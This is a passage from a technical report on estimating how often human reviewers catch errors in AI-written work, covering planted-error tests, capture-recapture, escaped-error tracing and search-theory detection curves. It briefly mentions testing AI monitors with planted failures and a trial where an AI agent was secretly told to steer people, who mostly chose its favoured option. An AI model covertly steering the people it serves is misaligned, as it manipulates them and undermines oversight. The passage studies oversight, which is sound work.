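Reviewers who recognise some planted errors as tests can have considerably inflated hit rates. If a reviewer recognises a fifth of the planted errors and flags all of those, and catches half of the rest, the measured hit rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. One remedy is to ask reviewers afterwards which outputs they suspected. If a reviewer caught 12 of 20 planted errors and says they had suspected five, all of which they caught, the hit rate without those five is 7 out of 15, or 47%. That figure may be too low, because someone who finds a strange error is more likely to suspect a test afterwards, so the organisers should report both. Neither figure corrects for a reviewer who suspects no particular output but reads more carefully all month because tests are running.

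Clinical laboratories use a weaker form of blinding. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites US rules that require laboratories to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patient samples, or face sanctions. For most tests, laboratories must process five of these samples three times a year, and they pass if they get at least four of the five right. Staff must handle the samples as they would patients' samples, but they usually know which ones they are because a testing programme sends them. A good score is therefore better evidence of what a laboratory can do when it knows it is being tested than of how it performs on an ordinary day.

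### Seeds make errors more common

Planting errors raises the error prevalence, and people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common. A team that reviews 400 outputs a month, four of them faulty, has a prevalence of 1%. Adding 20 outputs with planted errors makes 24 faulty outputs out of 420, or 5.7%. For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.90 who treats a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion gives a hit rate of 54% at the lower prevalence and 85% at the higher one. Real reviewers won't adjust their criterion that precisely, but the test could still overestimate the share of errors they catch in normal work.

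Planting two seeds a month would keep the prevalence near 1.5%, but the team would need ten months to collect 20 results. The organisers could also plant seeds at two different rates and see whether the hit rate changes, though detecting a modest change would take hundreds of seeds.

Airports avoid the problem by projecting threat images continuously. They do this partly to raise prevalence and so improve detection, which means screeners are tested under the same conditions they normally work in. A team that seeds its queue permanently can apply the measured hit rate to its current work, though the seeded errors take up about 5% of its reviewing in this example. If the team seeds for one month, publishes the hit rate and stops, that rate no longer reflects the conditions its reviewers work under.

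### Scoring the reviews

The organisers should write the scoring rules before they add any planted errors to the queue. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) shows how, although it tested AI coding agents. The study used 30 pull requests on copies of ten well-known open-source projects, with planted defects in 25 and none in the other five. For each defect, the experimenters first wrote an automatic check for that defect alone and confirmed that it found the defect in the pull request but not in the code before the pull request. When a pull request had several defects, they put each in a separate file so that one edit could not accidentally remove two.

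How strictly a test is scored can change the results even when the people being tested haven't changed. First-attempt pass rates on TSA's annual certification tests dipped in 2010, the year TSA staff took over scoring from a contractor. Officials told GAO that the new scorers had allowed less flexibility.

Counting false alarms requires someone to judge whether each flag is correct. This is fairly easy in baggage screening because a flagged bag normally goes to a secondary search, as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains. In code review, the author often disputes the flag and the reviewer drops it, which doesn't show who was right. Someone who is neither author nor reviewer should judge the flags on outputs with no planted errors, and will find that some of them are real errors. The log should count those separately from false alarms. It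 should also record how long the reviewer actively spent on each output, whether or not they flagged anything.

Logs can also have gaps. GAO found that nearly 14% of US airports reported no projected-threat results in fiscal year 2013. Some had switched the system off on new machines because the software was incompatible. Others had older machines that could not upload results, and nobody sent them in by hand. TSA had no process for checking that every airport had reported. GAO has since marked its recommendation on complete reporting as implemented. If teams that do 14% of an organisation's reviewing send nothing, and the others average a hit rate of 80%, the organisation's average could be from 69% to 83%.

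### Getting every seed out again

A planted faulty code change that a reviewer approves can reach customers within minutes, whereas a threat projected onto an X-ray image is never in the bag. For seeds, the approval button should therefore record the decision and then hold the change back. The organisers also need a register of every seed, hidden from reviewers, and an automatic block on releasing anything in it. Running the checks written for scoring on each release would find a seed that had got past the block under another name.

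*Fixed or Deleted?* ran its experiment on a copy of the project, which removes the danger almost entirely. But reviewers would know that a copy isn't the queue they work through every day. A team has to choose how much realism to give up for safety, and it should probably give up a lot for software that controls medical devices or payments.

Even if the release is blocked, a colleague or an AI coding tool that reads open pull requests could copy part of the faulty change into other work. The risk is greater for text, since a person can paste a paragraph from a draft contract into an email without any system detecting it. Withdrawing each seed as soon as the reviewer has decided limits copying, but it also tells the reviewer that the output was a test, and over time they learn what seeds look like.

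### Consent

In 2020 researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches to the maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system, without telling them. The researchers said they had stopped each flawed patch before it entered the code. In 2021 a senior maintainer barred the university from contributing, and the researchers withdrew their paper. The maintainers objected mainly to someone using their time and trust for a test without asking, rather than to the idea of a test.

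An employer can avoid most of this by announcing that seeding will happen and keeping the timing and content secret. Airport screeners know that the system projects false threats, and the test still works. The employer should also tell staff beforehand who will see the results and what could follow from a bad one. Even then, few employees can refuse, so their agreement counts for less than a volunteer's. And once managers use the scores to discipline people, reviewers have good reason to flag everything doubtful or to warn each other about seeded errors.

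### How many seeds a hit rate needs

Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 seeds. The hit rate is 60%, but another 20 seeds could easily have given 50% or 70%. The Wilson interval gives the range of detection probabilities that are reasonably compatible with the result. For a hit rate h measured on n seeds, it runs between the two values of

(h + z²/2n ± z√[h(1 − h)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 12 hits in 20 seeds, this gives about 39% to 78%. The more familiar formula, h ± z√[h(1 − h)/n], gives a similar range here but breaks down near the extremes. If reviewers catch all 20 seeds, it returns exactly 100% with no uncertainty, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

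| Seeds planted | Seeds caught | 95% Wilson interval | Detection-weighted coverage at 90% nominal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 23% to 88% | 21% to 79% |
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% | 35% to 70% |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% | 42% to 65% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% | 45% to 62% |
| 370 | 222 | 55% to 65% | 49% to 58% |

Estimating a hit rate h to within a margin of e on either side takes roughly z²h(1 − h)/e² seeds. For a hit rate of 60% and a margin of five points, that is 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.0025, or about 370 seeds. At half an hour per review, reviewing them would take 185 hours. A team that reviews 200 outputs a week and plants one seed for every 20 of them would need 37 weeks, and by then it may have switched to a different AI system that makes different mistakes.

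These intervals apply to one overall hit rate. If a team divides its 20 seeds among four error classes, each class gets five, and the top row of the table shows how little the team can learn about each. If one class matters far more than the others, it makes sense to put most of the seeds there and accept less precise estimates for the rest.

The formula also treats every review as independent, but reviews by the same person tend to succeed or fail together. This widens the margin if the organisers test only a sample of the staff whose work they want to describe, but hardly matters if they test everyone. For example, if real hit rates across a large staff have a standard deviation of ten points, 370 seeds give a margin of about eight points when spread over ten reviewers and about six when spread over 37. Adding reviewers is therefore often better than giving each reviewer more seeds.

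### Pooling reviewers, and why ranking them fails

One reviewer rarely sees enough seeds for a good estimate of their hit rate, so the estimate can also use colleagues' results. A *hierarchical model* does this by assuming that reviewers' hit rates vary around a team average, and estimating the average, the amount of variation and each person's rate together.

The first step is to separate real differences between reviewers from luck. If all reviewers had the same true hit rate of 60%, their scores on 20 planted errors would still have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the scores of a large group of reviewers have a standard deviation of 15 points, the variance not explained by luck is 15² − 11² = 104, so their true hit rates have a standard deviation of about 10 points.

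The model then pulls each person's score towards the team average, and pulls harder when the person has seen few seeds. In a common version, the estimate is

(hits + K × team average) / (seeds + K),

where K is the number of imaginary seeds that the team's record is worth. For an average of 60% and a true standard deviation of 10 points, K is 0.24 / 0.01 − 1 = 23. A reviewer who caught 16 of 20 seeds gets an estimate of 69%, not 80%, and one who caught 8 of 20 gets 51%, not 40%. Someone who caught 3 of 4 gets 62%, since four seeds show very little.

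K is uncertain in a small team. With five reviewers, a true standard deviation of 5 points might fit the data nearly as well as one of 10. K would then be 95, and the estimate for the reviewer who caught 16 of 20 seeds would drop to 63%. The model also has to allow for seed difficulty, or a reviewer who happened to get the hardest seeds will look worse than they are. Giving the same seeds to several reviewers makes this adjustment possible.

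Ranking reviewers by their raw scores on 20 seeds produces mostly noise, though managers will be tempted to do it. If ten reviewers all have a true hit rate of 60%, the top scorer will typically catch about 15 seeds (75%) and the bottom scorer about 9 (45%). Even when true rates differ, a reviewer with a rate of 55% will match or beat one with a rate of 70% about one time in five.

Minimum scores have the same fault. TSA checks screeners' scores monthly and requires anyone below a target to attend remedial training. If a company copied this with 20 seeds a month and a minimum of 50%, a reviewer with a true hit rate of 60% would fail in about 13% of months and have roughly an 80% chance of failing at least once in a year. The laboratory samples have the opposite problem, because a laboratory that gets only 80% of samples right will still pass a five-sample round 74% of the time.

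Ranking screeners becomes more reasonable when there are many more images per person. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that screeners who do better on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test. They conclude that projected-threat scores are better for comparing screeners than for estimating how often screeners catch real threats. Such comparisons are of little use for detection-weighted coverage, which requires the absolute detection rate.

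### Planted errors in AI work that people reviewed

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how often professionals catch errors planted in AI-written code or text. Pistillo and colleagues, who propose that AI companies disclose such results, write that no one has run or publicly shared such a test of the human reviewers who work behind AI monitors. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has tested the automated monitors of Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures of varying severity in records of AI agents' work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) also say in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that it is unclear how often AI-introduced errors escape human review. They rate retrospective studies of how well oversight worked as the most laborious of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies.

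In the nearest experiment on professionals, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to decide whether to accept a proposed code revision, varying the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. According to the summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, and the label had no statistically supported effect. Errors should therefore be planted in work as complex as what reviewers ordinarily check, because planting them only in short, simple changes would probably make reviewers look better than they are.

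It is less clear whether labeling code as AI-written changes how people review it. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 43.9% said they would block an AI-written pull request if they still had doubts about it, against 19.4% for a human-written one. People may not be as strict as they say they are, as the Singh experiment suggests. But in a laboratory study of 28 people by Tang and colleagues, telling participants that code came from an AI model increased some kinds of checking. A seed should therefore have the same label as real outputs.

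Studies of students have large samples but don't measure a hit rate. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, 89.57% of 2,636 sessions ended in success, but a session could include several exchanges with the AI, so the figure combines noticing a bug with repairing it. Students practising on exercises also expect mistakes, which a busy engineer may not.

In another trial, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, an AI agent was secretly assigned to favour one of the options it gave human participants, who chose that option 86% of the time. This does not imply a hit rate of 14%, because some participants would have chosen the favoured option without steering, and that option was not necessarily wrong.

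The best figures for text come from naturally occurring errors, not planted ones. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of about 88%. Speech recognition mostly gets words wrong, and clinicians who were in the room can check the note against their memory. A reviewer of AI-written code usually has no such memory of what the code was meant to do.

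## Checking the estimate against errors nobody planted

A hit rate measured with seeded errors shows how often reviewers catch the mistakes that the organisers thought to plant. To check whether it holds for real mistakes, an organisation can have someone review a sample of outputs again, compare the errors that two independent reviewers found, or trace errors that surfaced later back to the review that missed them. All of these checks tend to overestimate how often reviewers catch errors, because they leave out the errors that nobody ever finds.

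### Reviewing a random sample again

The organisers give second reviewers a random sample of reviewed outputs, in the version the first reviewers saw and without the first reviewers' verdicts or comments. A reviewer who knows that a colleague approved an output will expect to find no errors in it, and may demand more evidence before flagging one.

Suppose the sample has 300 outputs. The first reviewers correctly flagged 18 faulty ones, and the second reviewers find 12 more that the first reviewers approved. If no other outputs are faulty, the first reviewers' hit rate is 18 / 30 = 60%, with a Wilson interval of 42% to 75%.

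But second reviewers miss errors too. If they found only half of the faulty outputs that the first reviewers approved, then the first reviewers approved 24 and their hit rate is 18 / 42 = 43%. The second reviewers may have found less than half, since errors that got past one person are harder than average to catch. The organisers can help them catch more by giving them more time, the specification and extra tests, but they will still miss some.

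Real errors also take more reviewer time to collect than seeded ones. At half an hour each, reading 300 outputs takes 150 hours and yields 30 errors to learn from, while the same hours spent on seeded outputs would yield 300 results. But the second reviewers also find 12 faults that had done harm or were about to, and the errors are certain to be realistic.

Software teams have rarely inspected their work a second time. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a survey at Hewlett-Packard in which over half of respondents had never done so. At AT&T, some modules went without a second inspection even when the data indicated that they needed one.

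### Capture–recapture

If second reviewers also reread the outputs that the first reviewers flagged, without knowing which those are, we can estimate how often the second reviewers miss errors. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see what share of a later catch is marked. If a third are marked, the first catch was probably about a third of the population.

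Suppose reviewer A finds 20 errors in a set of outputs, reviewer B finds 15 in the same set, and 10 errors are on both lists.

| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **A found it** | 10 | 10 |
| **A missed it** | 5 | unknown |

If B's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether A found it, B's 15 errors are a fair sample of all the errors. A found 10 of those 15, so A's hit rate is about 67%. By the same reasoning, B found 10 of A's 20, or 50%. A's 20 errors are then two thirds of the total, which must be 30. In general, with n_A and n_B errors on the two lists and m on both,

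total = n_A × n_B / m = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The reviewers found 25 different errors between them, so about 5 escaped both. El-Emam and Laitenberger reach the same answer from the table. If the reviewers catch errors independently, the table's two diagonals have equal products, so 10 × the number both missed = 10 × 5.

Mills's method for estimating the number of bugs uses this formula too, with planted bugs in place of marked animals. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) report in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* that in 1973 Basin replaced the planted bugs with bugs another tester had found.

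Small numbers make the result shaky. The interval for A's hit rate, based on 15 errors, runs from 42% to 85%. If the lists have nothing in common, the formula divides by zero. Chapman's version avoids this:

total = (n_A + 1)(n_B + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

It gives 29.5 in the example. For two reviewers who found 4 and 3 errors with none in common, it gives 19, which is better than no answer but is very weak evidence of how many errors there are.

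Someone also has to decide which entries on the two lists are the same error, since reviewers may describe one fault differently or attach it to different places. If the person matching the lists recognises only 8 of the 10 shared errors, A's hit rate drops to 8 / 15 = 53%. False alarms from B also lower the estimate. If 3 of the entries that only B reported aren't errors, A's hit rate should be 10 / 12 = 83%, not 10 / 15 = 67%. Each flag therefore needs checking before it is counted.

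### Easy errors and shared blind spots

The formula assumes that B is equally likely to find an error whether or not A found it. In practice, B is a good deal more likely to find the errors A found, because those are probably the easier ones.

Suppose there are 40 errors, 20 easy and 20 hard. Each of two reviewers catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and so finds 18 + 2 = 20 errors, a hit rate of 50%. The reviewers have about 16.2 easy errors and 0.2 hard ones in common. The estimated total is therefore 20 × 20 / 16.4 ≈ 24 errors instead of the true 40, and the estimated hit rate is 82% instead of 50%.

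The size of the mistake follows from how A's and B's chances vary together from one error to the next. Let a and b be their chances of catching a particular error. The estimated hit rate for A is the average of a × b divided by the average of b, which equals

A's true hit rate + covariance(a, b) / B's true hit rate.

The covariance here is 0.16, so the estimate is 0.50 + 0.16 / 0.50 = 0.82. The covariance is zero if all errors are equally hard for either reviewer, and negative if the reviewers specialise, say A in security and B in design. With a negative covariance, their lists overlap too little, so the formula overestimates the total number of errors and underestimates the hit rates.

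Shared blind spots are the extreme case. Suppose the outputs in the first example also contain 10 errors that break a convention neither reviewer has heard of. The reviewers' lists don't change, so the formula still gives 30, but the true total is 40, A's hit rate is 50% and B's is 38%. Two reviewers from the same team, or two who rely on the same AI review tool, may well share such gaps.

A partial remedy is to split the errors into classes of similar difficulty and estimate each class separately. In the example with 40 errors, the estimate for the easy class would be about 20, which is correct. The hard class has too little data to correct the estimate. Each reviewer finds two hard errors, usually with none in common, and Chapman's formula then gives 8 instead of 20.

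### How the method did when the answer was known

El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated pairs of inspectors reading a document with 30 defects. They ran 48 combinations of defect difficulty and inspector ability 1,000 times each. Chapman's formula did best overall. The table shows its results for two inspectors who each catch 72% of easy defects and 8% of hard ones. The hit rates are calculated from the simulation's probabilities.

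| Easy defects | Hard defects | Median estimate of the total (true total 30) | True hit rate | Hit rate implied by the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 30 | 72% | 72% |
| 20 | 10 | 22 | 51% | 69% |
| 10 | 20 | 14 | 29% | 60% |

The implied hit rate falls far less than the true one, so a team whose work shifted towards subtle errors would barely notice the change. When the two types of error were closer in difficulty (hit rates of 48% and 32%), the median estimate for a mixed document was only 10% too low.

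El-Emam and Laitenberger can tolerate these errors better than a user of detection-weighted coverage can, because they wanted to know whether a document needs another inspection. In one of their examples, inspectors find 20 of 30 defects but the estimated total is 24, so the inspection seems to have caught 83% of defects when it caught 67%. Both figures are above the 57% threshold, so the decision is still right. Weighted coverage uses the percentage itself, which here would be overstated by a quarter.

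Briand and colleagues tested the method on real inspections at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where 25 software professionals had each read requirements documents alone. The eight document versions each had between 15 and 29 known defects. For these defects, the experimenters had put back mistakes that were made while the documents were being written or discovered later in development. Briand and colleagues combined the individual defect lists for every possible team of two to six inspectors and compared the estimated number of defects with the true number.

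The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the six estimators met the study's standard, which ruled out a median error above 20% or occasional wild overestimates. The best estimator for three inspectors was 27% too low at the median. With four or more, estimators that allow defects to differ in difficulty were the most accurate. Accuracy improved most as the number of defects rose from 6 to 12. Adjusting the estimates by the error measured on earlier inspections had theoretical problems, which the data confirmed.

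A team that has one or two people review each change is therefore using the method where it works worst. It could get more than 12 errors by pooling them across many changes, but each change would still have only two readings. An earlier trial at Bell Labs is less useful as evidence because its researchers did not know the true number of defects. They asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors said yes, but they would not have known about the defects they had all missed.

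### Tracing escaped errors

Reviews can also be judged by what goes wrong afterwards. When an error surfaces, someone finds the output that introduced it and looks up who reviewed that output and how. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies do this regularly for random samples of code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of how staff monitored training runs. They call it an *oversight effectiveness retrospective*. For each output, the company would record:

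- whether a person reviewed it, and what kind of review it was
- how much AI systems helped with the review
- what defects it had and how severe they were
- whether each defect came to light during review, between review and release, or after release.

The company would then report the share of outputs with defects and the time until discovery, separately for each level of severity. Recording the kind of review would also help show whether silent approvals catch anything, which is unclear from ordinary logs. Comparing silent approvals with reviews that include comments could mislead, because reviewers probably comment more on risky changes, which may cause more trouble even after a better review.

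If reviewers caught 60 errors in a quarter's outputs and 20 more were found later, the apparent hit rate is 60 / 80 = 75%. That is right only if every error the reviewers missed has been found. If reviewers caught R errors, E more were found later, and a share q of missed errors is ever found, the hit rate is R / (R + E/q).

| Share of escaped errors ever found | Errors that escaped | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
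| 100% | 20 | 75% |
| 50% | 40 | 60% |
| 25% | 80 | 43% |
| 10% | 200 | 23% |

Nobody knows q, and it depends on the testing and monitoring that follow review. If a company cuts its testing budget, it will find fewer escaped errors, and its reviewers' hit rate will appear to rise. Chan and colleagues add that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI ones, which would make reviewers of AI work look better than reviewers of human work. The organisers could get a rough value for q by running seeded errors through the later tests in an isolated copy of the product, but the estimate would again depend on whether the seeded errors are realistic.

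Delay causes a similar problem. If each month's reviews catch 60 errors and miss 20, and the missed errors surface evenly over ten months, the hit rate appears to be 60 / 62 = 97% after one month and 60 / 80 = 75% after ten. To compare periods fairly, the organisers should count only missed errors that surface within a fixed time of approval, say 90 days, and leave out any month too recent for the full 90 days to have passed.

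Some errors can't be traced to one review. A missing check has no faulty line to look up, and two changes can each be sound but fail together. An output may also become wrong because its requirements changed after approval, which isn't the reviewer's fault. Errors in outputs that nobody reviewed belong in a separate count, since no reviewer missed them. Chan and colleagues point out that many outputs mix human and AI work, so a company may need to label which parts came from AI.

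### Flat reverts, thinner review

An easier version of this is to count reverts and quick repairs, as He and colleagues did at the company where comments and human review had become scarcer. If reviewers had been letting more faulty code through, developers should have had to undo or fix more of it. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier ones fell slightly across the company, as reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4 while all pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 1.8.

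Another check was whether the author of a merged pull request opened a bug fix in the same repository within 7 or 14 days. This happened about five percentage points more often after AI-labelled changes than after other changes. But authors also opened new features about five points more often after AI-labelled changes, which suggests that they were just busier. The difference between the two effects was 0.3 points at 7 days and 0.6 at 14, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

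He et al. take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out some harm. They call the measures coarse because the AI label may go to safer changes, a growing number of pull requests dilutes the share of reverts, and neither measure detects incidents or code that becomes harder to maintain. They also had no file-level data to show whether a fix repaired the change before it. About 45% of pull requests were followed by a fix within a week anyway, so a few extra repairs would be hard to see. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, but without the company's issue tracker, they couldn't tell whether these repaired old code or new AI-written code.

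The revert rate can stay flat even when reviewers start catching far fewer errors, if they caught only a small share to begin with. Suppose weighted coverage at this company fell from 18% to 11%. The share of errors getting through would rise from 82% to 89%, so with the same number of errors in the code, about 9% more would escape. A revert rate of 2% would rise to roughly 2.2%, a difference that chance could produce between two months of 10,000 pull requests each.

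The rate may also have stayed flat because the automated reviewers caught errors that people no longer caught, or because the AI-written code had fewer errors. The flat rate is still evidence against the idea that human review had been stopping most of the errors that lead to reverts and that nothing had replaced it.

### When planted and real errors give different answers

Many disagreements between the hit rates on seeded and real errors are noise. A caught 12 of 20 seeds (60%) and 10 of 15 real errors (67%), but the intervals for the two rates overlap almost entirely. If the gap is too wide for noise to explain, the organisers should compare the hit rates within each class of error, because the seeds may contain more of the easy classes than ordinary work does.

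A seeded hit rate that remains higher than the rate from real errors is probably too high. Briand and colleagues cite a 1984 argument by Musa and colleagues that seeded defects are much easier to find than natural ones. Suppose seeded errors give a hit rate of 80% and the second review gives 60%. Second reviewers miss errors too, so even 60% is probably too high, and averaging it with 80% would make the overestimate larger. The team should use 60% or less, which at 90% nominal coverage gives a weighted coverage of at most 54%, not 72%.

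A seeded hit rate that is lower than the hit rate on real errors is harder to interpret. The seeds may be unusually difficult, especially if they come from errors that had already escaped once, or the checks on real errors may miss a class of error that the seeds include. To find out which, the organisers can give the missed seeds to the second reviewers and run them through the later tests. If these checks also miss the seeds, the absence of such errors from the real-error data means little, and the seeded rate is the better estimate for that class. If they catch the seeds easily but hardly ever find similar errors in real work, such errors are probably rare, and the organisers should give them less weight in the overall hit rate.

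The team should report both figures and use the lower one unless it has a good reason to prefer the higher. Older results offer a rough check on surprising figures. A literature review that El-Emam and Laitenberger cite found that formal software inspections, often with several people reading, caught 57% of defects on average. A team that estimates a 90% hit rate for one reviewer reading AI-written code quickly should look for the errors its method leaves out.

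## Turning review time into a detection probability

A hit rate from a seeded test or a second review holds only for the conditions in which the organisers measured it. If reviewers spent twenty minutes on each output during the test and spend eight now, the rate is probably too high, and few organisations could afford to repeat the test whenever the pace of review changed. A *detection curve* gives a detection probability for each amount of review time per item. A common form is

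p(t) = P(1 − e^(−t/T)).

Here t is the time spent on the item. P is the ceiling, the share of errors the reviewer would catch with unlimited time. T sets the pace: after T minutes, the reviewer has caught 63% of what they will ever catch, and after 3T, 95%. With P = 80% and T = 10 minutes, the curve gives:

| Minutes on the item | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 15% | 31% | 51% | 69% | 76% | 80% |

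The formula follows if the reviewer has the same chance each minute of finding any error they can recognise but haven't yet found. In the example, that chance is just under 10%. The first ten minutes add 51 percentage points to the detection probability, the next ten add 19 and the ten after that add 7.

### A formula for finding submarines

The curve comes from search theory. According to *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026), the theory began in a US Navy research group looking for an efficient way to detect submarines during the Second World War. Bernard Koopman wrote its founding papers.

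The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* gives his derivation. An observer follows a path of length L through an area A and sees anything within a strip of width W. If the path is cut into n equal pieces scattered over the area at random, each piece covers a fraction WL/(nA) of the area, and the chance that every piece misses the target is (1 − WL/(nA))^n. As n grows, this approaches e^(−WL/A), so the probability of detection is 1 − e^(−WL/A). The exponent WL/A is the *coverage*, the area the observer could have swept divided by the area to be searched. At a coverage of 1, the observer finds the target 63% of the time, because a random path crosses some places more than once and misses others.

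In review, t/T takes the place of coverage. T is the time a reviewer needs to go over as much material as the output contains, so it should grow with the length of the output. If T is 10 minutes for a 200-line change, it is 20 minutes for a 400-line one, and 10 minutes of review catches 31% of the errors instead of 51%. The line count should leave out generated files that nobody needs to read.

In Koopman's formula, the detection probability approaches 100% as search effort increases, and *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* proves the same for one kind of optimal search plan. Someone who looks at the right patch of sea for long enough will see the lifeboat, but a reviewer who doesn't know a convention can miss a violation of it no matter how long they look at the line. P allows for errors of this kind.

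Most reviewers don't read at random either, but one who reads every line of a change in order and often misses mistakes may still follow the random curve quite closely. An observer who sweeps an area in parallel tracks and never overlooks anything within range finds every target at a coverage of 1. This advantage over random search shrinks when each look is unreliable. The Coast Guard works out the case of an orderly searcher who has a 50% chance of noticing the target on each look. At a coverage of 1, this searcher has had two looks and finds the target 75% of the time. With a 25% chance per look, four looks give 68%, not much better than the random searcher's 63%.

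Shubert (1975), in *Modeling a Random Search*, objected that the derivation treats the pieces of the path as independent, which is impossible for a searcher who has to travel from one place to the next. He instead modeled a searcher who wanders at random along a line. The chance of detection then rises at first with the square root of time, which is faster than Koopman's formula allows, and the average time to find the target grows roughly with the square of the line's length. A reviewer following function calls from file to file moves less randomly than this searcher, but T may still grow faster than the length of the change when the change is large and tangled.

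### The first few minutes

Psychologists who study the trade-off between speed and accuracy use a similar curve. In a typical experiment a signal tells participants when they must answer, so the experimenter controls how long they have. Sensitivity stays at zero for a short time, then rises and levels off:

d′(t) = λ(1 − e^(−β(t − δ))) for t greater than δ.

λ is the ceiling, β the rate of improvement and δ the delay before the person knows anything useful. The decisions in these experiments usually take a second or two, but review probably has a delay as well, since a reviewer has to work out what a change is for before they can see that it is wrong.

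The delay affects how a team should divide its time, and a manager who pushes for more reviews per hour is assuming that it is short. Suppose each output contains one error, P is 80% and T is 10 minutes. With no delay, a reviewer with an hour can catch 3.0 errors on average by giving ten minutes each to six outputs, or 3.8 by giving five minutes each to twelve, because the early minutes are the most productive. But if the reviewer spends the first three minutes of every review understanding the change, the six longer reviews catch 2.4 errors and the twelve shorter ones catch 1.7.

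### What speed studies have found

Much of the evidence on speed comes from the Personal Software Process (PSP), a training course in which engineers write a series of small programs, review their own work and log their time and defects. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs from the course, one of 371 and one of 246. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or slower caught more than half of the defects in code and nearly two thirds of those in designs. Review speed still made a difference after they adjusted for the developer's ability.

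Reviews at faster speeds caught less, though the gap is modest. Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, compared them using data from the same course:

| Share of defects caught in PSP self-reviews | Faster than 200 lines an hour | At the recommended speed |
|---|---|---|
| Code, programs in C | 42% | 52% |
| Code, programs in C++ | 44% | 53% |
| Designs, programs in C | 48% | 67% |
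| Designs, programs in C++ | 50% | 57% |

Chance could explain the difference in the last row. In the code reviews, whether a review was fast or slow accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variation in results. Many reviews caught all of a program's defects or none, as happens when a small program has only a few. Paulk found no particular speed at which results clearly improved.

Engineers also differ widely in the share of defects they catch. *An Analysis of Code Defect Injection and Removal in PSP* (Vallespir and Nichols, 2012) followed 80 engineers through the last three programs of a later version of the course. On average, they caught 62% of their coding defects in code review, but the standard deviation between engineers was 31 percentage points, so a curve for the average engineer would describe few of them well.

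*When Is It Cost Effective to Use Formal Software Inspections?* (McCann) gives much higher figures at the same nominal speed. Its model of inspections at Lockheed Martin puts the share of defects caught at 1 − 0.00075R, where R is the number of lines per labour hour of preparation. The share is therefore 85% at 200 lines per hour and 55% at 600.

McCann and Paulk both leave out defects that nobody ever found, so both overstate the share that reviewers catch, and McCann's higher figures must have other causes. One is that his inspections take more labour. In his example, preparing for and holding the inspection meeting takes four labour hours for 200 lines at R = 200, against about one hour for a PSP engineer reviewing alone at that speed. His inspections also use several people, while PSP engineers check their own work. Finally, McCann simulated his published data to have the same characteristics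 as data from a private project, so outsiders can't check the fit.

McCann's straight line also can't hold at every speed, since it reaches zero at about 1,330 lines an hour. He advises using a curved model near either end of the range. A detection curve with P = 90% and T = 21 minutes for 200 lines matches his line at both 200 and 600 lines an hour, but at 1,200 lines an hour the line gives 10% and the curve gives 34%. An organisation swamped with AI-written code is likely to need estimates for such speeds, and a curve fitted to careful inspections provides very little evidence about detection at those speeds.

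### Why industrial data give mixed answers

Paulk also had records of 162 code inspections from a project that maintained a high-reliability system. Teams that went faster than the recommended 250 lines an hour caught 72% of defects, while teams that stayed within that rate caught 61%. The difference could be due to chance. Paulk suggests the project had so many other quality controls that a weakness in one hardly mattered. Teams may also have gone faster through code whose defects were easy to spot.

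Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, examined inspection records from NASA. In projects before 1995, inspections that kept to the recommended number of pages per hour found 15.6 defects on average, compared with 7.4 for the others. From 1995 onwards the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, which is no real difference, although only 23 of the later inspections kept to the recommended pace. In the combined data, inspections at the recommended pace found more defects per page but fewer per hour of effort, as expected if each additional hour of review finds fewer defects.

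The largest of these studies covers 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code at Cisco over ten months. An article on CMCrossroads by the firm that sold Cisco its review software recommends reading no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and says that above 1,000 the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all. This advice may be sound, but the study measured defects found per thousand lines and did not count the ones reviewers missed, so a fast review that found little could mean either a careless reviewer or clean code.

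The article shows how ambiguous that measure is. Reviewers found hardly any defects in changes that the author had annotated beforehand. The firm examined 300 of these reviews and concluded that the authors had already caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. It therefore took a low defect count as a sign of good code in these reviews, but as a sign of bad reviewing in fast ones. Both conclusions could be right, but the defect count alone doesn't show whether the code was good or the reviewing was bad.

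### Why average review time misleads

Since the curve flattens, extra minutes on a long review add less than the same minutes would add to a short one. Two teams with the same average review time can therefore catch very different shares of errors. With P = 80% and T = 10 minutes:

| How a team spends an average of ten minutes per item | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| Ten minutes on every item | 51% |
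| Two minutes on half, eighteen on the rest | 41% |
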